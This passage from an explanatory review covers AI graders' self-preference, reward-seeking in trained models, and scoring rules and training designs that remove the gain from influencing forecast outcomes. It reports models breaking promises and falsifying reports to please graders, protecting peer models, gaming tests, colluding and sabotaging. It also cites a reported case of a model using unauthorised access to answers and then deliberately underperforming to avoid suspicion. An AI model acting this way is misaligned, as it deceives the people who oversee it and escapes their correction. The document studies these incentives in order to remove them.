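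The models then graded the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two of the ten graders gave almost everything the same few scores. After the researchers excluded those two and adjusted for quality and leniency, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

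They next matched each grader's own selections with equally good ones from other models, and labeled each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made no detectable difference. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six of them both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

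Familiarity can't explain this, because the graders received identical selections under both labels. The result doesn't demonstrate self-interest either, since no reward depended on the grades. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the scores for novelty and overall quality but lowered the score for feasibility. A grader trying to help its own work win would have no obvious reason to lower its feasibility score.

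A company can reduce this bias by hiding authorship from the grader, but many systems reveal it. For example, when a model revises an answer it drafted, the instructions may identify the draft as the model's own.

### Stakes that come from training

A grade influences training when developers use it as a reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested an extreme version of this with a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. After each answer, the model chose a number from 0 to 9, and training used that number as the answer's reward. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to rate itself highly. But training still reinforced the kinds of answers that the model rated highly.

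By the end, the model's answers differed widely across the 60 runs. In one run, it praised its own answers as complete, well structured and worth full marks. In others, it claimed to have feelings or its answers turned into strings of hyphenated words. In half the runs, the prompt included a message that the model was in training and could use the rating to shape itself. In the other half, the prompt only requested a rating. The model had the same stake and influence in both halves, so comparing them can show only the effect of that message. Zhong describes the work as a toy project.

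*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in environments with loopholes, including one based on self-evaluation, often learned to exploit them without any instruction to do so.

Training can teach a model to exploit one loophole, such as by skipping difficult tests, but it might also teach the model to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which these beliefs guide the model's behaviour.

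Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't just imitate an example.

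Both copies then received a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but they could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

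The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later models weren't just more responsive to the documents in general.

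These experiments come much closer to showing a response to incentives than the studies of self-preference. Both copies of the model had the same power to finish the task and differed only in their beliefs about what was rewarded. The evidence is still indirect because the tests didn't deliver any reward. The researchers also can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one side, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tasks.

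The researchers used documents because telling a model outright what its grader wants can backfire. In some of their examples, models recognised the statement as a test and chose the user's preference because they expected the test to reward that. Such a model would look indifferent to its grader even though it was doing what it thought the grader wanted.

In a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking. It doesn't overturn the o3 result, because the models and their training differ.

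One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

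Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 training episodes. If the episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to be rewarded. With 100 environments, it has only 10. A habit of working out what the grader scores highly could be rewarded in all 1,000 episodes in either case. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was diverse enough.

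This would be awkward for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks. But the argument depends on one habit of reasoning about graders carrying over between environments. If the model has to guess differently for each grader, the advantage will be smaller.

### Protecting other models and misreporting results

A model might also have a stake in what happens to another model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite work by Potter and colleagues on *peer preservation*, in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Lu and Bengio suggest that models could have learned this by imitating human writing, in which people often protect their companions at some risk to themselves. If so, the behaviour would not depend on the protecting model getting any reward.

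That would matter if a company asked one model whether it should replace another. The grader could influence the decision, and its training might have given it a preference about the answer. But leniency alone wouldn't prove that it had such a preference, because leniency could also come from a general reluctance to give bad marks, as it may have in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

An agent's flattering account of its own work is similarly difficult to interpret. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely play down problems and write code that handles only the known test cases in order to score well. But an agent may also overstate a result because it has misjudged the result, as the patch reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

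Understating a result can be better evidence of a response to incentives than overstating one, because overconfidence can't explain an understatement. Højmark and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A single case doesn't show how often models change a result because of how somebody might judge it.

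### The missing experiment

Sorting the findings by stake and influence shows how little of the evidence concerns the two together.

| Evidence | Stake | Influence | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, unit tests | Later reward | Current prediction or move | Response to an incentive, through selection |
| Xu and colleagues, hiring | None shown | Full control of the choice | Bias, probably mostly towards machine-written text |
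| Spiliopoulou and colleagues, answers | None shown | Full control of the grade | Small bias in some models |
| Yu and colleagues, crisis reports | None shown | Full control of the grade | Almost no self-preference |
| Chae and colleagues, labels | None shown | Full control of the grade | Bias caused by the label |
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Believed reward from the grader | Can finish by breaking a promise | Response to a believed incentive |
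| vigji, Olmo 3 | Believed reward from the grader | Choice of behaviour | Neither |
| Zhong, self-rating | Training reward | Full control of the rating | Unclear, since neither stake nor influence varied |

None of these experiments independently varies a system's stake in an outcome and its influence over that outcome. Context swapping comes close, because a learner can still change its environment but no longer benefits from doing so. Højmark and colleagues change what the grader is supposed to reward, but they don't compare models that can affect the result with models that can't.

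The timed tasks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave to agents would suit such an experiment. An agent would first forecast how long a task will take. In half the trials it would then do the task itself, and in the other half a separate copy would do it without seeing the forecast. Each half would include some agents trained with a reward for accurate forecasts and others trained with a reward that didn't depend on accuracy.

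| | Reward ignores accuracy | Reward depends on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy does the task | Ordinary forecasting error | Effect of the stake alone |
| The forecaster does the task | Effect of influence alone, such as a habit of sticking to its own forecast | Effect of both, such as waiting until the forecast comes true |

Let *Y* be the share of runs that finish within 5% of the forecast time, with the first subscript showing whether the agent has a stake and the second whether it has influence. The part of the effect that requires both is

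$$(Y_{11}-Y_{01})-(Y_{10}-Y_{00})$$

Suppose the share is 8% with neither a stake nor influence, 10% with a stake alone, 12% with influence alone, and 45% with both. The small increase from a stake alone occurs because the reward makes agents forecast a little more carefully. The combined effect is (45 − 12) − (10 − 8) = 31 percentage points. The researchers could check the agents' logs to see whether the agents achieved these results by waiting or rushing.

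An experiment on graders would keep the work and its label the same, but vary whether the grader is rewarded when the work passes and whether its own grade or somebody else's decides the result. In some trials, experimenters should reward the grader when the work fails, so that general leniency isn't mistaken for a response to the reward. They should also try creating the stake through training as well as describing it in the prompt, because a model that reads about a reward may suspect it is being tested.

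## Questions and scoring rules that remove the gain from influence

An agent whose score depends on its own deadline forecast can gain by waiting until the forecast comes true. Managers can stop rewarding this without knowing whether the agent would do it. They can change the question, or how they turn the answer into a reward, so that influencing the outcome earns the agent less or nothing.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

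A *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a procedure for this, which would work as follows for the June release:

1. The managers ask for the probability that the product will ship by 30 June, and the oracle writes down an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is an *erasure event*, which might happen one time in 20.
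3. If there is no erasure, the oracle's episode ends immediately with a reward of zero. Only then do the managers read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until 30 June, checks whether the product has shipped, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *I* is 1 if the erasure event *E* happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is the scoring rule. An answer that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so

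$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting its best prediction of what would happen if nobody read its answer. It would get no reward for persuading its keepers to release it, because they see only answers that carry no reward.

In the earlier example where managers backed promising projects, the chance of shipping after a forecast *p* was 0.36 + 0.4*p*, and an agent scored with the Brier score did best to forecast 80%. If the chance is 45% when the managers see no forecast, a counterfactual oracle does best to forecast 45%. The managers can still react to its forecast, but the oracle no longer gains from their reaction.

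Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the difference as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. Under ordinary scoring, the forecast can affect the score by changing the release:

$$\text{forecast} \to \text{managers' reaction} \to \text{release} \to \text{score}$$

For the counterfactual oracle they draw two copies of the world, a *twin network*, and only the copy without a forecast leads to the score:

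$$\text{forecast} \to \text{managers' reaction} \to \text{release}$$

$$\text{no forecast} \to \text{managers' reaction} \to \text{release} \to \text{score}$$

In both versions, the forecast also has an arrow directly to the score, because the scoring rule compares the forecast with an outcome. In the twin network, this arrow is the only path from the forecast to the score, so the oracle can raise its score only by correctly predicting what would happen without a forecast.

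### What the hidden answers cost

If managers read the 45% forecast, they will raise the actual chance to 54%, so the forecast will be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 companies in their toy economy. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

This kind of answer can be what people want from a warning. If a government would do nothing about Covid without a forecast, the oracle predicts a surge, and the government can then prevent it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will be self-defeating. But the government can't learn from the oracle's answer whether its measures will be enough, and the managers can't get a date from it that they can promise to a customer.

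The oracle also learns slowly. If a company asks about one release a week and hides one answer in 20, the oracle gets a score about once every five months. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions in the same erasure event and adding up the scores. The hidden cases must also be informative. For example, the oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment when they can't see the oracle's answer.

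Managers who find the answer hidden must not ask a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle does best by predicting what happens after they read the second one's forecast, which may itself affect the release. This rule would be easy to break in an office where anyone can open another copy of the same model.

Holtman's version avoids hiding real answers. The system has a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, chooses the answer that would score best there, and shows that answer to real people. This saves the cost of erasures, but the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen that they have never seen. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those told them equally little about the current one. (Scientist AI, a proposal in the next section, also uses counterfactual questions.)

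Erasures don't help if the agent can affect the release in other ways. An agent that also writes the code could cut the chance of shipping from 45% to 5% and forecast 5%, which would lower its penalty in the erased cases from 0.2475 to 0.0475. Only one case in 20 counts, so the average gain is 0.01. But the reward for an accurate forecast shrinks by the same factor, and a developer who scales the rewards back up will also restore the gain from sabotage.

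The design removes the gain that comes from the score itself, but not any interest the agent already has in the outcome. Rare scoring also makes such an interest more dangerous, because it lowers the average penalty for misreporting. An agent that believes 70% and reports 90% loses 0.04 on average under the ordinary Brier score. If it is scored only in the one case in 20 when its report is erased, it loses 0.002 on average, so even a slight interest in keeping the project funded could outweigh the reward for honesty.

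### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* limits influence directly. It must choose one of the answers that its users have listed as safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". It is hard to persuade people with a single word, but they still read it, so the answer can still bring about what it predicts.

Suppose the managers treat "yes, it will ship" like a forecast of 100% and "no" like a forecast of 0%. The product then has a 76% chance of shipping after a yes and a 36% chance after a no, so "yes" is right 76% of the time and "no" is right 64% of the time. An oracle that gets a point for each correct answer scores higher on average by saying yes, even though "no" would have been the better guess if nobody had heard it.

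Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same when people read it. They also warn against splitting a long answer between oracles. Two oracles that can each send five bits can together send a ten-bit message, which may be long enough to be dangerous. Users should check and reward one part of the answer before they ask for the next.

### One forecast for each plan

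A *conditional forecast* gives a separate prediction for each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they predict temperatures under different amounts of air pollution. In the release example, the managers could ask for the chance of shipping if they cut a feature and the chance if they keep it.

For this to work, Boeken and colleagues require the plan to *separate* the forecast from the outcome. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the forecast to affect the release only by affecting which plan the managers choose:

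$$\text{forecast} \to \text{plan} \to \text{release}$$

There must be no hidden factor that influences both the plan and the release. If there is none, someone who knows the plan learns nothing more about the release from the forecast. The Covid example meets the condition if the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing.

Separation fails if the developers also read the forecasts and relax when the numbers are high, because the forecast then affects the release without changing the plan. It can also fail if the managers have private information. Suppose they cut the feature either because of the forecast or because they have heard that the team is in trouble. If they cut it after a forecast that favoured keeping it, the team is probably in trouble, so the chance of shipping after a cut depends on the forecast.

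Boeken and colleagues prove that if a principal knows only which arrows the diagram contains, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the plan separates the forecast from the outcome. An agent that also works on the product has its own arrow to the release, and asking it for conditional forecasts doesn't remove that arrow.

Even with separation, the managers have to decide how to reward the forecasts. In the earlier example, cutting the feature gave a 50% chance of shipping and keeping it gave 25%, but an agent rewarded by the Brier score did best by reporting 20% for cutting it.

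Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the original version of this example in 2010, along with a general result. Suppose managers always choose the plan with the best forecast and pay a single forecaster by a *symmetric* rule, one that ignores which outcomes they prefer. No such rule can guarantee that they choose the best plan. Hudson (2024) tries to overcome this result in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Managers can get around it by choosing partly at random, paying more for outcomes they like, or asking more than one forecaster.

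### Sometimes trying the other plan

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this truthfully, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because the market pays only for improvements and she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

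Their solution has two parts. The company must give every option some chance of going ahead, and it must divide the score by the probability of the option it takes. Suppose the managers of the release follow the higher forecast nine times in ten and choose the other plan one time in ten. The expected penalty for honest forecasts is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.25}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.1875}{0.1} = 0.4375$$

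If the agent says 20% for cutting the feature, the two plans swap probabilities, and the penalty is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.1875}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.3^2}{0.1} = 0.5275$$

The probabilities cancel, so the agent can't gain by changing which plan is more likely. The lie lowers its expected score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point misreport, just as it would if the managers could test both plans. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked are worth more.

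To get honest forecasts this way, the managers must sometimes choose the worse plan, which here lowers the chance of shipping on time from 50% to 47.5%. They could try the worse plan only one time in a thousand, but they would then have to multiply its score by a thousand, and a system in training would rarely receive that score. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to carrying out a very bad option if a random draw selects it. Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts needs this randomness, since nobody has a reason to be accurate about an option that will never go ahead.

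### Paying with a share of the result

A principal who always wants to follow the best advice can instead reward the expert when the outcome is good. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study experts who recommend an action and predict its result. An expert paid only for the accuracy of that prediction could earn a perfect score by recommending something certain to fail, so they propose giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

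Suppose the managers offer the agent 100 shares that each pay $1 if the product ships on time. The price starts near zero and rises by a cent with each share. If the agent recommends cutting the feature, it expects each share to be worth 50 cents, so it buys 50. They cost about $12.50 and it expects them to pay $25, for a profit of about $12.50. If it recommends keeping the feature, it expects each share to be worth only 25 cents, so it buys 25 and expects a profit of about $3.13. It therefore recommends cutting the feature, which gives the product the better chance of shipping on time, and the managers can read its estimate of that chance from the number of shares it buys.

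These shares also discourage sabotage. In the earlier example, an agent working on a release with a 60% chance could raise it to 90% by fixing a bug or cut it to 5% by breaking something. Its expected profit on the shares would be $18 if it did nothing, $40.50 if it fixed the bug and about 13 cents if it broke something. The agent can still gain from its influence, but only by making the managers' preferred result more likely. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this works only if no expert can bet against the project.

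The method depends on the managers rewarding what they really want. If a half-finished product counts as shipped, the agent earns as much for releasing one on 30 June as for releasing a finished one. Hudson objects that people often find it hard to specify their preferences, and that an outcome might change those preferences or people's ability to report them honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which always rewards the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. For example, the managers can't pay extra for an accurate estimate of how likely the release is to slip by more than a month, because the extra payment could lead the agent to recommend a worse plan whose delays are easier to predict.

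Boeken and colleagues found that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the principal knows that the plans differ in value by more than some minimum amount and caps the bonus at that amount. In the release example, the two plans' chances differ by 0.25. Suppose the agent receives 1 if the product ships, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty), which is at most 0.2. It then expects 0.65 if it is honest and 0.41 if it steers the managers to the worse plan. With a maximum bonus of 5 instead, it would expect 4.25 for honesty and 4.31 for steering, so it would do better by steering.

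This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose result has to cover plans that are almost equally good. With two such plans, even a tiny bonus might change which one the agent recommends.

### Taking predictability out of the score

Boeken and colleagues' other solution doesn't reward the agent for success. If the principal could subtract *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the Brier penalty that even an honest forecaster incurs, only the penalty for error would remain, so a correct forecast would score zero however uncertain the event was.

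One release isn't enough to estimate *q*(1 − *q*), but several similar ones are. Suppose *n* teams receive the same forecast *p* and follow the same plan, and a share *s* of them ship on time. The managers can then charge the agent

$$(s-p)^2 - \frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}$$

The second term removes the part of the gap between *s* and *p* that comes from chance. A single charge may be too high or too low, but on average it equals the squared difference between the forecast and the actual probability. This holds with as few as two teams, though the charge then varies widely.

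If a forecast of *p* makes the actual chance 0.36 + 0.4*p*, a forecast of 80% makes it 68% and has an average penalty of 0.0144. The accurate forecast of 60% has an average penalty of zero. The exaggerated forecast had the better Brier score, but it does worse here because making the release more certain no longer improves the score.

This method works without separation, as long as a correct forecast exists. But it doesn't help to choose between correct forecasts. The newspaper's AI would score zero for forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run. Similarly, an agent asked about two plans could score zero whichever plan the managers chose, as long as its forecast for that plan was right. It would have no reason to steer them toward the worse plan or away from it.

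An agent that works on the products can still lower its penalty by influencing the outcomes, because the correction assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. Suppose it forecasts 60% for ten teams and then makes sure that exactly six of them ship. The first term is zero, and subtracting the second, 0.6 × 0.4 / 9, gives a penalty of about −0.027, which is lower than an honest forecaster could expect.

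### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove the gain from predictability by comparing forecasters with each other. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. For two forecasters, A and B, under the Brier score, A's expected payment is

$$(p_B - q)^2 - (p_A - q)^2$$

where *q* is the actual chance under the plan that the managers choose. The *q*(1 − *q*) term has disappeared because both forecasters face it. If the managers choose a plan that is easier to predict, A's score improves but so does B's, and the difference between them stays the same. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adds that making the world harder to predict doesn't pay either, since it hurts all the forecasters equally.

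The managers also need a rule for choosing a plan when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, they believe the more optimistic forecast for each plan, then take the plan that looks best. The table shows how this works for the release, where the true chances are 50% if the managers cut the feature and 25% if they keep it.

| A's forecasts (cut, keep) | B's forecasts (cut, keep) | Managers' choice | A's expected payment |
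|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Cut | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | Cut | −0.09 |
| 50%, 90% | 50%, 25% | Keep | −0.42 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Keep | 0 |
| 50%, 25% | 20%, 25% | Cut | 0.09 |

If B is honest, A loses by undervaluing the better plan or overvaluing the worse one. If both undervalue the better plan, neither loses, but A can gain 0.09 by switching to an honest report. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, both are honest about the best plan and the managers choose it. Conversely, any symmetric scheme that achieves this must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to find one by accident.

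Managers can also use a long list of detailed plans, which leaves forecasts fewer ways to affect the result once a plan is chosen. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not what to order, so a pessimistic forecast could still lead the professor to order a cheaper meal. Managers can find the best of 1,024 plans in ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining plans with the other.

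#### What the forecasters must know

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If only one does, it may gain by steering the managers to the plan its rival is most wrong about. Suppose A knows the true probabilities, but B believes and reports 45% for cutting the feature and 48% for keeping it. If A is honest, the managers cut the feature and A earns only 0.0025, because B was nearly right about that plan. If A instead reports 45% for cutting it, B's 48% for keeping it becomes the highest forecast, so the managers keep the feature and A earns 0.0529 from B's larger mistake.

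Hudson regards this as less of a concern when both forecasters come from the same model. He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for how their forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, models became very accurate about whichever action the simulated user took, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user did better.

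Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Steering faded faster when two slightly different forecasts from the same model competed than when Hudson stopped rewarding it. This is encouraging evidence about training, but the environment was artificial. The two forecasts differed only through random changes to one network, so the experiment didn't test forecasters with substantially different information.

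#### Collusion and outside stakes

The forecasters' combined payment is always zero, so they can't increase it by colluding, but the managers also can't reduce it to punish a lie that all the forecasters tell. If A and B both want the feature kept for some other reason, both can say 20% for cutting it and lose nothing. Each could earn 0.09 by betraying the other, but copies of one model may not do so, especially if their developer rewards them jointly. With a joint reward, the zero-sum payments cancel out and give them no reason to be honest.

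Coordination can also help honest forecasters. In Hudson's model, two competing forecasters are still enough for honesty if the managers average the forecasts instead of taking the highest. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh several misleading ones. Honest forecasters may then have to act together, or the managers must sometimes leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

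Competition between forecasters doesn't protect the release from one that can work on it. Suppose A and B both know that the chance is 50%, and B forecasts 50%. A could forecast 5% and then break something to lower the chance to that level. B's forecast would be off by 45 percentage points and A's by zero, so A would expect to earn 0.45² = 0.2025. If A instead forecast 90% and fixed a bug to raise the chance to 90%, it would expect to earn only 0.4² = 0.16. Sabotage earns A more here because it moves the chance further from B's forecast.

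### Compensation and audits

Boutilier proposes rules that compensate experts who have a stake in the decision, so that they have no reason to prefer one option. For example, if continued funding is worth 0.05 to an agent, the managers could pay the agent 0.05 whenever they end the funding. A proper scoring rule can then reward honesty as usual.

The managers must know how much the funding is worth to the agent, which may be hard to work out for an AI system whose stake comes from training. If the funding is worth 0.05 and they pay only 0.03, a stake of 0.02 remains. As Chen and colleagues note, Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. The method therefore suits a forecast of interest rates better than a forecast of a release that the managers might cancel.

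An audit can work without a scoring rule. The fine for misreporting described earlier reduced exaggeration under the Brier score but didn't eliminate it. Chan shows that the fine does eliminate it if the expert otherwise receives a fixed payment. With a fine equal to the squared gap between the report and the accurate forecast, the expert's best report in the 60% example falls from 63.3% to 60%. Even the smallest fine is enough, because the expert no longer earns anything for making the event predictable.

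For a human expert, this resembles a salary with a penalty for misconduct, and an investigator might obtain documents that show what the expert really believed. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract it from the reward during training, but would first need an independent estimate of the right forecast. If the auditor wrongly thinks the chance is 70%, the agent earns the most reward by forecasting 70%. The audit therefore replaces the agent's influence over the release with dependence on the auditor's judgment, and the managers have to make sure the agent can't influence that judgment too.

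## Training a predictor without regard to the effects of its predictions

The scoring rules above are meant to keep a forecaster from improving its score by influencing outcomes. A developer can also try to train a model without ever reinforcing a forecast because of how people reacted to it. People will still read the model's forecasts and react to them, but those reactions will not have shaped its training.

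### Treating the outcome as given

Whether training rewards influence can depend on a detail of the method. In the earlier example, managers back projects that look likely to succeed, and f(*p*) = 0.36 + 0.4*p*. The accurate forecast is 60%, but the best-scoring one is 80%.

Suppose a model forecasts 80% for many releases, and 68% of them ship. After each one, the developer adjusts the model slightly in whichever direction would have lowered its penalty for the outcome that occurred. This calculation treats the outcome as given and ignores the testers that the forecast attracted. The average slope of the penalty is then

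$$2\,\big(p-f(p)\big)$$

which is 0.24 at a forecast of 80%, so the adjustments push the forecast down. At 60% the slope is zero and the forecast stays where it is.

With the same managers and scoring rule, the developer could instead use a *policy gradient* method, a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the model tries varied forecasts and training strengthens the ones that scored well. Those scores include each forecast's effect on the release, so the slope becomes 0.4*p* − 0.32. At 60% the slope is −0.08, which pushes the forecast up, and the slope reaches zero only at 80%.

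Oesterheld and colleagues show that adjusting to outcomes as given has the same average effect as a gradual form of repeated retraining, so under suitable conditions it also leads to a fixed point. Policy gradients reward influence, and so does training a model to estimate the score of every possible forecast and give the one with the highest estimate. That model will also end up at 80%.

The same distinction appears in *regret*, a standard measure of learning defined as how much better a rival forecaster would have scored. If the rival is scored on the outcomes that followed the model's forecasts, a model that always forecasts 80% has an average regret of 0.0144, because a rival forecasting 68% would have scored that much better. A model that always forecasts 60% has zero regret. But if the rival's forecasts could also change the outcomes, the 60% model would have a regret of 0.008, because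 a rival forecasting 80% would have scored better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when regret is calculated with the outcomes held fixed, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average forecasting error does.

None of this selects a good fixed point. In the bank-run example, the result still depends on the newspaper's first guess. Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless think a model trained this way could be safer, because which fixed point it chooses depends on accidents of training and serves no goal.

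### The Scientist AI design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a whole system around this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor *disinterested*, meaning that training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio directs the research, is developing the system, called Scientist AI. An earlier version appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed training an AI to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it.

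Training a model to imitate people could unintentionally give it a stake in the outcomes it predicts. Language models first learn to predict human writing, which is full of plans, flattery and threats, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the models pick up human drives from it. Developers then reward answers that people like, which also gives the models an incentive to please people.

Scientist AI would therefore learn from a dataset that separates facts from *communication acts*. Suppose a team leader writes in May, "We will ship in June." The dataset records only that the leader wrote this. During training, the predictor must also assign a probability to the product shipping in June, which is one possible explanation for the statement. Another is that the managers were getting nervous. Only direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

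Developers finalize this dataset before training starts. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of starting beliefs, the *prior*, on the dataset. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so the predictor approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, but it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

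Much of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what sorting text into facts and communication acts must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, which makes a full version expensive to try, though they suggest that experiments that do start from one could provide some evidence.

### What the training may not use

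*Consequence-invariant training* is the central part of the design. In plain language, its rule is that training may not reward or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The rule applies to the training loss, the way training updates the model, and the choice among *checkpoints*, the versions of the model saved during training.

The rule forbids rewarding a model for persuading people. It also forbids some ordinary good practice, such as deploying several checkpoints for a few months and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate. With the managers above, this selection would favour a checkpoint that forecasts 80% over one that forecasts 60%, even if every earlier step of training had treated outcomes as given. Developers have to compare checkpoints on the fixed data instead.

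This training still allows the predictor to predict the effects a forecast would have. It can lose points for misjudging those effects, but it can't gain any by issuing the forecast to cause them.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition uses relabellings of the possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if applying such a relabelling to the questions leaves its answers unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it affects any predictor and its relabelled version in the same way.

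One of their examples shows that accuracy alone doesn't prevent a predictor from steering outcomes. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up is whatever the predictor forecasts, between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

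Swapping up and down is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at 5 and −5 must sum to 100%. Driving the number to 10 requires a forecast of 75% at both, which violates this constraint. Driving it to 0 requires 25% at 5 and 75% at −5, which satisfies the constraint, so the definition does not rule out that kind of steering.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant. A real predictor makes lopsided errors, especially early on, so they require only the training to be invariant. They argue that a loss that rewards predictions for their consequences would violate the formal definition, but they leave for future work exactly how that definition relates to the plain-language rule.

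### Choosing which forecast to publish

A counterfactual oracle can only predict what happens if nobody reads its answer. The Scientist AI predictor can also estimate the chance that the product ships if the managers read a forecast of 60%, because the design treats publishing a forecast as an action with effects of its own. A separate program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast *q* that remains the predictor's answer after publication:

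$$q = Q\big(\text{ships} \mid \text{publish } q\big)$$

Here *Q* is the predictor's probability. If it has learned how the managers respond, the scaffold publishes 60%.

In the bank-run example there are three such forecasts, and the scaffold has to choose among them by an explicit rule that people can audit. If the rule is to minimize harm, the scaffold publishes 10%. Somebody has still chosen how likely a bank run will be, but the choice is written in code instead of depending on a first guess. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. In the Covid example that would be 50%, but cases would then certainly surge, so the forecast would still be off by 50 percentage points.

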